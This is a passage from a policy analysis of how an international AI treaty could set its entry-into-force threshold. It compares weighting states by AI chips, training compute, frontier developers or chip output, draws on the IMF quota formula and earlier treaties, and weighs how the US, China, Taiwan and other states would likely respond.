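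A threshold of 75 per cent is barely better. The United States would need only three more points, which Europe could supply. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The United States may also come to meet the higher threshold alone. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that it took 78 per cent of new AI computing capacity in the first half of 2026. If it kept taking that share of additions while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds chip sales growing, its share of the stock would rise from 72 to nearly 76 per cent. Europe 2031 instead expects the American share to fall to just under 70 per cent by 2031.

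Raising the threshold from 75 to 90 per cent changes nothing in the table for training compute or developers, because the United States and China together hold nearly all of both. But when states are weighted by developers, a 90 per cent threshold lets any state with one developer block the treaty if the list has fewer than ten names. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, counts only one leading AI laboratory in Europe, the French company Mistral. If drafters added Mistral to the seven developers within ten points of the best score, France would have an eighth of the total, or 12.5 per cent, and could block the treaty.

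A stricter list would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers, all American, so a treaty that adopted those five would let the United States meet any threshold by itself. Counting models instead of developers avoids very small totals. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, uses Epoch's data to count 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China and 17 from elsewhere. That gives the United States 57 per cent and China 34 per cent, which produces the same results as the ten-point list at all three thresholds.

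### China on the line

Under a 90 per cent threshold for installed chips, China's position depends on how the treaty measures them.

| Measure | China's share | All other states | Can the treaty start without China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, by owner | 5% | 95% | Yes |
| Computing capacity, from customs and production records | 10% | 90% | Only if every other state with chips ratifies |
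| Electrical power of the chips, by owner | 11.5% | 88.5% | No |
| Computing capacity of known large clusters | 15% | 85% | No |
| Number of chips | 18% | 82% | No |

The first and third rows describe the same chips. Europe 2031 finds from Epoch's ownership data that China has about 5 per cent of the world's capacity in H100-equivalents but 11.5 per cent in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The last row comes from 何, who gives China 18 per cent of chips but 10 per cent of computing capacity. Chinese negotiators who wanted a veto could therefore ask for a different unit without disputing the data.

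If China holds exactly 10 per cent of the world's AI chips, whether the treaty can enter into force without it depends on the threshold's wording. The other states together can meet a threshold of "at least 90 per cent" (Kyoto and Paris both used "at least"), but not one of "more than 90 per cent". The difference is mostly theoretical, since even under "at least", the treaty would fail without China if any other state with an AI chip also refused to ratify.

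Even a 5 per cent share of the chips would give China some leverage. A 90 per cent threshold lets states with 10 per cent of the chips stay out, and China's refusal would use up half of that. Europe's chips would account for the other half, so if European states also held out, the treaty could enter into force only if every other state with chips ratified it.

China's share also affects how much the two largest holders need other states. On the cluster figures, the United States and China together have exactly 90 per cent and could meet the threshold alone. On the customs figures, they have 82 per cent and would need another 8 points from other states. On the ownership figures, they have about 76 per cent and would need about 14 more points.

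### Averaging several shares

Drafters who didn't trust any one quantity could combine them in a composite index. State *i*'s weight would be

$$S_i = \sum_k v_k s_{ik}$$

where *s*ᵢₖ is its share of quantity *k* and *v*ₖ is the importance that the treaty gives to that quantity. The values of *v* add up to 1. The next table gives each of the four quantities a value of one quarter, and uses the lower estimate of China's training compute and the ten-point list of developers. It counts the chips installed in Taiwan under "everyone else".

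| Component | United States | China | Taiwan | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 72% | 10% | 0% | 18% |
| Training compute | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Developers | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Logic dies | 5% | 4% | 90% | 1% |
| Index | 57% | 15.75% | 22.5% | 4.75% |

The United States can still meet a 55 per cent threshold by itself. Under the higher estimate of Chinese training compute, it would have 49 per cent and need a partner, but that partner could be Taiwan instead of China.

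A 75 per cent threshold on the index could be met despite large gaps in coverage. The United States and Taiwan together hold 79.5 per cent, so the treaty could enter into force without China, which has 43 per cent of the frontier developers. It could also enter into force without Taiwan, because all other states together hold 77.5 per cent. Their large shares of data centres and developers would offset Taiwan's absence in the index, but they would make only a tenth of the world's advanced logic chips, so a treaty that depended on tracking new chips would fail from the start.

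The ratifying states can hold none of a quantity and still reach the threshold if that quantity's weight *v* is no larger than 1 − *q*. With four equal components, the threshold has to be above 75 per cent to guarantee that the ratifying states make any chips. At 90 per cent, the United States, China and Taiwan each have a veto, and together they hold about 95 per cent, enough to meet the threshold without any other state. The index then works much like a list of three required states, but takes far more calculation.

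Averaging makes the weights steadier. If DeepSeek gained 1.6 points and joined the ten-point list, China's share of developers would rise from 43 to 50 per cent, but its index share would rise by less than two percentage points. Averaging also reduces the effect of each measurement error, though it brings in more errors.

### How the IMF bargains over its formula

The International Monetary Fund, or IMF, lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. It gives each member a quota, which determines how much the member must contribute, how much it can borrow and most of its voting power. A composite formula is supposed to guide these quotas:

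$$Q_i \propto (0.50\,Y_i + 0.30\,O_i + 0.15\,V_i + 0.05\,R_i)^{0.95}$$

*Y* is the member's share of world GDP, *O* its share of openness (its trade and other current payments with the rest of the world), *V* its share of economic variability and *R* its share of international reserves. The GDP measure gives 60 per cent weight to GDP at market exchange rates and 40 per cent to GDP at rates that adjust for local prices. The adjusted rates favour poorer countries. The exponent, called the compression factor, slightly reduces the shares of the largest members.

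Each of the formula's four variables has been disputed. A group of experts had recommended a formula with only GDP and variability. According to an IMF paper that tested the recommendation, the directors who represent members did not fully agree with it, and several insisted that any formula needed wide support. By July 2003, IMF staff reported broad support for a simpler formula with at most four variables, with GDP as the most important, but "important differences remained". The formula that members agreed on in 2008 includes all four variables.

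*The Principal Components Approach to Quota Formulation at the IMF* (Nguema-Affane, 2014) found that openness and variability are so closely correlated with GDP that they add very little to a measure of economic size. They can still matter to an individual member, since a small country that trades heavily gains from the openness term. Their 45 per cent share of the IMF quota formula looks more like a compromise to reach agreement than a considered view of what makes an economy large.

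The agreement didn't settle the argument. In a later round of simulations, IMF staff removed variability from every option and compared ways of redistributing its 15 per cent weight. In another set of IMF calculations, one version set aside 5 per cent of a quota increase for members that had made voluntary contributions. Boston University (2025) considered it politically unfeasible to apply the 2008 formula. In its *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, the IMF (2026) acknowledged that members disagree about whether the formula still meets its own principles, which include simplicity and broadly acceptable results. Members have agreed to work on a new formula while avoiding excessive change in any country's share in a single review.

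Progress on realigning IMF quotas has been slow. The previous review produced no realignment, and the current one is due to end in 2028, according to *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* (Boston University Global Development Policy Center). Governors approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas in December 2023, but it was still waiting for members' consent in August 2026, when *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reported a new deadline of 15 November. Changes to quotas need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block any of them.

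An AI index would invite the same bargaining, because small changes in the formula would decide which states had a veto. Negotiators could borrow the IMF's four weights.

| Order of the weights (50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent) | United States | China | China's position at a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, training compute, developers, logic dies | 73% | 13% | Not needed |
| Developers, installed chips, training compute, logic dies | 64% | 26% | Indispensable |

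Nobody has a scientific reason to prefer one order over the other. Compression could matter too. If all other states are treated as one, an exponent of 0.95 lowers the American share of the index with four equal components from 57 to 55.5 per cent, which still meets a 55 per cent threshold. An exponent of 0.9 lowers it to 53.9 per cent, so the United States would need another state to ratify as well.

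The IMF can keep lending under its old quotas while members argue about new ones. A treaty that isn't yet in force has no earlier weights to use, so negotiators would have to settle every weight before adopting the text.

### Requiring shares of two quantities

A double condition requires the ratifying states to hold a set share of each of two quantities, so a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Of the five invented states, Arland has 45 per cent of quantity A and Cestria has 65 per cent of quantity B, so each would have a veto if both thresholds were 60 per cent. If the treaty instead applied the 60 per cent threshold to the average of each state's two shares, Arland would have 27.5 per cent and Cestria 38.5 per cent, and neither would have a veto.

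If ratifying states must meet the threshold under both quantities, any state that is indispensable under either one can keep the treaty from entering into force. Adding a second quantity can therefore give more states a veto, but it can't remove an existing one.

With 55 per cent thresholds for both installed chips and logic dies, the United States meets the first condition and Taiwan the second. The combined rule adds Taiwan, whose factories a treaty on chip supply badly needs, but leaves China out. Raising both thresholds to 75 per cent requires only a few more percentage points of installed chips. At 90 per cent, it is still borderline whether the installed-chip condition requires China to ratify, and China's 4 per cent share of logic dies is too small to make its ratification necessary under the other condition.

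Lowering the second threshold would not remove Taiwan's veto unless the new threshold were about 10 per cent or less, because all other states together make only about a tenth of advanced logic dies.

The state that the rule adds depends on the second quantity. In the next table, installed chips remain the first condition and both thresholds are 75 per cent.

| Second quantity | Indispensable states |
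|---|---|
| Logic dies | United States and Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | United States and South Korea |
| EUV machines | United States and the Netherlands |
| AI chip design | United States |
| Developers within 10 points of the best score | United States and China |

If the treaty credits chips to the company that designs them, the double condition has no effect, because the United States leads in both quantities. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show that the choice between company headquarters and place of production can change a country's position count. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and find that Swiss companies are linked to nine of the positions they record, but production and operations in Switzerland to only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. They add that neither kind of link proves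 that a government controls the activity.

A much broader definition of output would make China look important. Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, counts semiconductors, computing infrastructure and equipment for digital services as AI-related goods. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* gives its export shares as 18 per cent for China, 12 for Taiwan and 11 for Hong Kong. If the treaty counted Hong Kong's exports as Chinese, China would have 29 per cent and a veto at a 75 per cent threshold. But this category covered $3.8 trillion of trade in 2025, so it mostly measures trade in electronics. Hong Kong also re-exports many goods made elsewhere.

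Pairing installed chips with developers is the most direct way to bring in both major powers. It works at 75 per cent but not at 55, since China's 43 per cent of developers is just short of the 45 per cent line. It also depends entirely on the ten-point definition, because with a seven-point limit the United States would have every developer and the rule would no longer require China's ratification.

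The new deadlocks come from states that hold different vetoes. Under the rule with logic dies, Taiwan might want American security guarantees before it opened its fabs to inspectors, while the US Senate might want the fabs covered before it voted. Each could reasonably wait for the other, as the shipping and recycling states did for fourteen years under the Hong Kong Convention. Even if neither state bargains, a second veto lowers the odds that the treaty enters into force.

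China could cause a worse deadlock by insisting on joining before Taiwan, as it did with the World Trade Organization. China would then have a veto too, because Taiwan could not join until China did. Under a simple threshold for installed chips, a dispute about Taiwan's status would subtract very little weight from the total, but under the double condition it would keep the treaty from entering into force.

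### Naming the states

The last alternative is to list the states that must ratify. If the treaty named the United States and China, nobody would have to estimate smuggled chips, convert Huawei's processors into H100-equivalents or decide whether Alibaba is at the frontier. China's ratification would be required whether it had 5 or 15 per cent of the world's chips, and no company could change the result by merging or moving its headquarters. Each government would also know whose ratification it was waiting for.

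By current figures, those two states hold most of what a treaty on training would need to cover. They have 82 per cent of installed chips, or between 76 and 90 per cent across the three main estimates, and nearly all the training compute. Every developer within ten points of the best score is also based in one of them. But they make only about 9 per cent of logic dies, so a treaty on chip supply would need more states to ratify it.

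A longer list of required states is riskier because no other state can make up for a listed one that refuses to ratify, as the test ban treaty's list of 44 shows. A list of two is much less risky, although either country could still keep the treaty out of force for good.

A list also stays the same when a new AI power appears. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up with the United States and China, and several earlier treaties took far longer than that to enter into force. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of AI data centres in announced projects across the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil.

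Some newcomers may not need a giant site. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) explain in *Pooling Europe's compute* that until recently developers had to concentrate their chips in one place to train the most advanced models, which was hard in Europe because its power supply was limited and its chips were scattered. Distributed training, which splits a run between several sites, could let European countries pool their chips. A new AI power could then emerge through an agreement between governments, faster than anyone could build one giant site.

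A weighted threshold would handle most of these newcomers no better than a list. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2031, so even the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, once complete, would give the Emirates little more than 1 per cent. The campus could train a dangerous model, yet the Emirates would be far below the 10 per cent a state would need for a veto under a 90 per cent threshold. Europe would reach 10 per cent only in the forecast's more ambitious case, in which it has 15 per cent by 2031, and only if the treaty counted it as one party. The weights would also have to use current figures, because a table frozen in 2026 would miss Europe's growth, just as a list would.

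Drafters could instead allow states to be added to the list later. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that may later admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. They want changes to require approval from only a few parties, so that the agreement can be updated quickly. But the Council would exist only once the agreement was in force, which is too late to change who must ratify.

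An entry-into-force clause can include its own procedure for adding states to the list of those that must ratify. This procedure could operate before the treaty starts, because the general law of treaties applies such clauses from the day negotiators adopt the text. The clause could let the United States and China add a state jointly, or add one automatically when it passes a fixed level of computing capacity. The automatic version would again require some measurement, but inspectors would need to know only whether one state had passed the level, not the world total. Either version would give the added state a new veto. A country close to the level might build more data centres to get one, unless the treaty closed the list on a set date.

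## Which quantities would the major powers accept or resist?

No government has said publicly whether or how an AI treaty should weight states for entry into force. Any account of their preferences is therefore an inference from what they have said about governing AI, what they would gain or lose from a given share, and how they behaved in earlier negotiations.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

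The US government opposes international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

President Trump made the same point to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, though reports differ over one word. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while the Turkish translation in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has him opposing "globalist" regulation. The first version would rule out strict limits of any kind, while the second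 leaves room for a deal with China alone. In either case, the present administration would probably refuse to ratify a global treaty, whatever quantity its threshold used. But treaties can outlast presidents, and American interests are a better guide than current policy to what a later government might accept.

China says it wants common rules for AI. Its foreign ministry advocates giving the United Nations a central role in "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi has called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

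A plain count of ratifications would fit China's stated position best, since it weights states equally, as the UN General Assembly does. China's AI organisation in Shanghai uses such a count, but joining that organisation doesn't require China to give anything up. In the nuclear test ban talks, which affected its weapons, China insisted that its rivals join before the treaty took effect. It would probably do the same if a treaty limited its AI developers.

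### What the 2026 talks produced

China and the United States discussed AI within their regular trade consultations for the first time in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). However, the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

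The United States and China don't even use the same name for the subject. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), calls it "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Neither commitment limits what a country may build. The White House fact sheet didn't define "incident", and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of mid-November public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

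Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The AI result he described afterwards was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

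All this is far from binding terms. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He cited different perceptions of risk and a lack of data. The lack of data would also make it harder for negotiators to agree on each state's share.

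The talks could eventually help with that. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, suggested at the same event that the two sides start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Governments that get used to accepting each other's incident reports might later accept each other's chip counts. But the two sides are still competing, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

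### Installed chips

The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI chips, so it could block any treaty that weighted states by their chips and set a threshold like Kyoto's or Paris's. It could avoid the treaty's obligations without a veto by not ratifying, but it might want a veto to avoid the treaty's effects on countries that don't join. If South Korea and the Netherlands joined a treaty with trade restrictions like the MIRI draft's and the United States did not, American companies could lose their main supplier of memory, and American chip factories could lose their supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

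The safeguard disappears once the United States ratifies, because the US share alone would meet a 55 per cent threshold. Senators would ask what China had promised, and the clause would not require China to have promised anything. If the United States held back, it alone would be keeping the treaty out of force. An administration that rejects global governance might not mind the blame, but one that wanted a treaty would. A future US government would therefore probably accept installed chips as the weight only if the threshold were high enough to require China's ratification too.

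China has the opposite problem, because American export controls have kept its stock of chips small. Chinese negotiators could fairly say that this weight would write US trade policy into the treaty. The newest controls strengthen that complaint because they also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes them as limiting what several countries may provide. If the treaty credits chips to the state where they are located, China would get no weight for the chips its companies rent abroad. Crediting the user's state would help China, but the United States is unlikely to reward an activity it is trying to stop.

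China's low share is partly its own choice. Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, while China builds up its own chip industry. He has an interest in describing the export controls as moderate, but China has restricted chip imports before, which makes his account more plausible. China seems to value independent supply more than a large stock of chips, and it probably wouldn't reverse that policy to gain weight in a treaty.

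Secrecy is another reason for China to resist. Declaring a small stock would confirm that the export controls work, while declaring a large one would draw attention to smuggling and invite tighter enforcement. Leaving the estimate to foreign researchers would avoid both admissions but let outsiders decide China's rank.

Yet a low rank has one advantage for China: with a 55 per cent threshold, the treaty could bind the United States while China stayed outside, free of the obligations and the blame for delay. Climate delegates from countries in transition preferred thresholds that gave them this freedom. American negotiators would see the same possibility and have good reason to refuse.

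The Gulf states would probably like a weight based on the number of working chips on a state's territory. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are planning large data centres, many of them for American companies, and all of those chips would count towards their weight. They would want a late reference date because their largest sites are unfinished. The United States could accept the location rule, since a percentage point or two would rarely affect its own veto. But the Gulf states need American permission to import the best chips, so the United States could limit their weight by delaying licences. They are therefore unlikely to use their ratifications against American wishes.

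### Training compute

A government that accepts limits on training runs can't easily argue that the size of its training runs is irrelevant. Weighting states by training compute also matches the American government's view of the race. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Trump writing in September, "We are leading China, and all others." The European Union already uses training compute in its AI Act to identify the general-purpose models that need the most supervision, so its officials know how to collect the figures.

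The United States and China would both have reasons to refuse, the first being the disclosure required. American developers would have to reveal the size of unreleased models to a body that includes their Chinese competitors' government. China's share depends on records that outsiders haven't seen, and its government could withhold them until it knew what share it wanted to report.

The United States and China would also dispute how to count models trained on another model's answers. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly. If the treaty added the original model's compute to that of a copy, China would gain weight only if its government admitted that Chinese companies had copied American models, so it would probably prefer the lower weight.

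Europe would have almost no weight either way. EU governments might still support this quantity if they thought it would bring the United States and China into a treaty, but it would give them little to bargain with.

### Frontier developers

China's best case for a high rank is the quality of its models. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the top Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily. If a treaty counted developers within 5 per cent of the best score, no Chinese developer would have qualified in May on these figures, but at least one would have by October. Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask for a late reference date and a generous definition of which developers count.

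A count of developers is also easier for China to accept because it reveals little. Chinese companies publish their models, and many let anyone download them, so the government wouldn't have to declare any chips. With the ten-point definition and a 75 per cent threshold, China would have the same veto as the United States. This would suit the Chinese government, which says it wants a relationship with the United States based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

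China might still object to how the treaty explained the number. After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for slower AI development, cooperation with China and continued chip controls, China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China would find it easier to sign a treaty that called the same companies leading developers than one that called them sources of danger.

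A count that put China nearly level with the United States would be politically awkward for the US government, because it would contradict the claim to a commanding lead and might strengthen China's position in other negotiations. But a US government that wanted a treaty would also want to avoid being bound by it without China, and of the four quantities, this one provides that protection at the lowest threshold.

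Britain would gain weight if the treaty counted Google DeepMind as British, but it probably wouldn't press for this because the United States would lose weight. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China and about sixty others signed. The British government might do better to offer its AI Security Institute as a neutral judge of which models are at the frontier.

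The European Union has little to gain from a short list of developers, since Mistral would be its only entry. It would benefit more from a minimum number of ratifications, because its 27 member states would supply almost half of the 55 that Kyoto and Paris required, provided the treaty counted them separately. The Paris rule doesn't count the EU's own ratification on top of its members'. In return for 27 ratifications, EU governments could ask for definitions that match their existing law.

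### Chip output

Of the possible quantities, China would be most certain to reject a state's share of advanced chips. China's own share is tiny, and a separate share for Taiwan would imply that Taiwan can consent to a treaty for itself. A treaty that couldn't enter into force without Taiwan would be even worse for China, because every government that wanted the treaty would have a reason to negotiate with Taiwan.

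China made Taiwan a priority in its 2026 meetings with the United States. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), on the leaders' May meeting, judged that Beijing was encouraging the United States to pressure Taiwan while trying to prevent new export controls. The Heritage Foundation (2026) expected China to try to move the United States closer to its position on the island. In September, an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion was still waiting on a White House review, and Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". A separate share for Taiwan in an AI treaty could become another negotiating chip. American officials would want inspectors in Taiwan's factories, but they could get that through a side agreement and give up the share.

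Taiwan would have the strongest reason to accept. A formal role in bringing a global treaty into force would be the kind of diplomatic gain it has rarely had since losing China's UN seat in 1971. But if Taiwan delayed ratification to obtain security guarantees, supporters of the treaty might blame it, and it could lose some of the sympathy it depends on.

South Korea would have almost no weight if the treaty counted logic dies, but could have a veto if it counted memory. Its government might not want that veto, because Samsung and SK Hynix both have memory factories in China and large customers in the United States, so either power could punish South Korea for ratifying at the wrong time. The Netherlands would face similar pressure if the treaty counted lithography machines. American officials have already pressed the Dutch government over exports, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine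 to China. Both countries might prefer to accept inspections of their factories but let other governments bring the treaty into force.

### States with almost no compute

Most of the world's governments have a negligible share of any of the four quantities. They can influence when the treaty takes effect only through the minimum number of ratifications, and the usual minimum gives them very little influence. If the 193 members of the United Nations may join and the treaty needs *n* ratifications, a group of states can block it only if the group has more than 193 − *n* members.

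| Minimum ratifications | Refusals needed to block | A group that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 139 | None of the usual blocs |
| 97 | 97 | A large majority of developing countries |
| 140 | 54 | All the African states |
| 167 | 27 | All the EU's members |

The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, has about 134 members. Even if all of them refused to ratify, enough other states would remain to reach 55 ratifications. Individual states also have little bargaining power, because when a treaty is five ratifications short, more than a hundred governments could supply them.

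These governments would therefore probably want a higher minimum number of states, as climate delegates from small countries did. They might offer to ratify in return for access to computing capacity or training for their engineers. China is well placed to organise them because its AI organisation had 38 founding members by November, more than two-thirds of a 55-state minimum. The United States could recruit its own partners in the same way, and the number of ratifications would then reflect diplomatic influence more than concern about AI.

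A larger minimum would also delay the treaty, because dozens of parliaments would have to debate a limit that doesn't affect anyone in their country. The United States and China have little reason to accept this unless they want the legitimacy that wide membership brings. China's emphasis on the United Nations suggests that it wants that legitimacy, at least while it has to give up little to get it.

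Small states have more influence earlier, during negotiations, if the text is adopted by consensus, because a single government can then hold up the whole draft, including the choice of weight. The larger powers can get around such a block by moving the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to adopt it. Supporters of the nuclear test ban did this in 1996 after India blocked the treaty in Geneva.

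### Why not let the two powers settle it themselves?

If no AI treaty can work without the United States and China, the two could negotiate with each other and become bound at the same moment by exchanging their ratifications. The United States and Russia did this with New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, which took effect when their foreign ministers exchanged documents in Munich in February 2011. Neither country had to fear being bound alone, and they didn't need to calculate each state's share of some quantity to decide when the treaty would take effect.

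Events in 2026 support this view. Trump and Xi met three times by November and expect to meet again in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The incident channel and the understanding on military AI came from these bilateral contacts. A direct deal also avoids most of the quarrels over rank, because China wouldn't have to accept a low share of chips and the United States wouldn't have to accept Chinese parity in developers. But even a direct deal may be far off. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible".

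The reply is that two countries can restrain themselves without restraining everyone else. Suppose the United States and China stopped acquiring AI chips while factories elsewhere kept the world's stock growing 2.5-fold a year. Other states now hold 18 per cent of the chips. If they bought all the new ones, they would hold about two-thirds of the world's stock after a year:

$$\frac{0.18 + 1.5}{2.5} \approx 0.67$$

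No group of buyers could find the money and electricity that quickly, and American export rules would stop many of the sales. But even a fraction of that growth would worry two governments that had given up their own growth.

The United States and China might therefore want other states to join before their own limits took effect, and a weight could measure how many of the important ones had joined. The treaty could name the two countries as required parties and apply a weighted threshold only to everyone else. A threshold of two-thirds of the chips held by other states would be about 12 of their 18 percentage points. Europe has about 5 of those points, too few to block the treaty alone. Neither the United States nor China would have to accept a rank, because their chips wouldn't be in the total.

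The direct route remains more convincing for a treaty on training than for one on chip supply. A purely bilateral treaty would also be hard to reconcile with China's calls for a central UN role, though American officials who object to global governance might prefer it for that reason.
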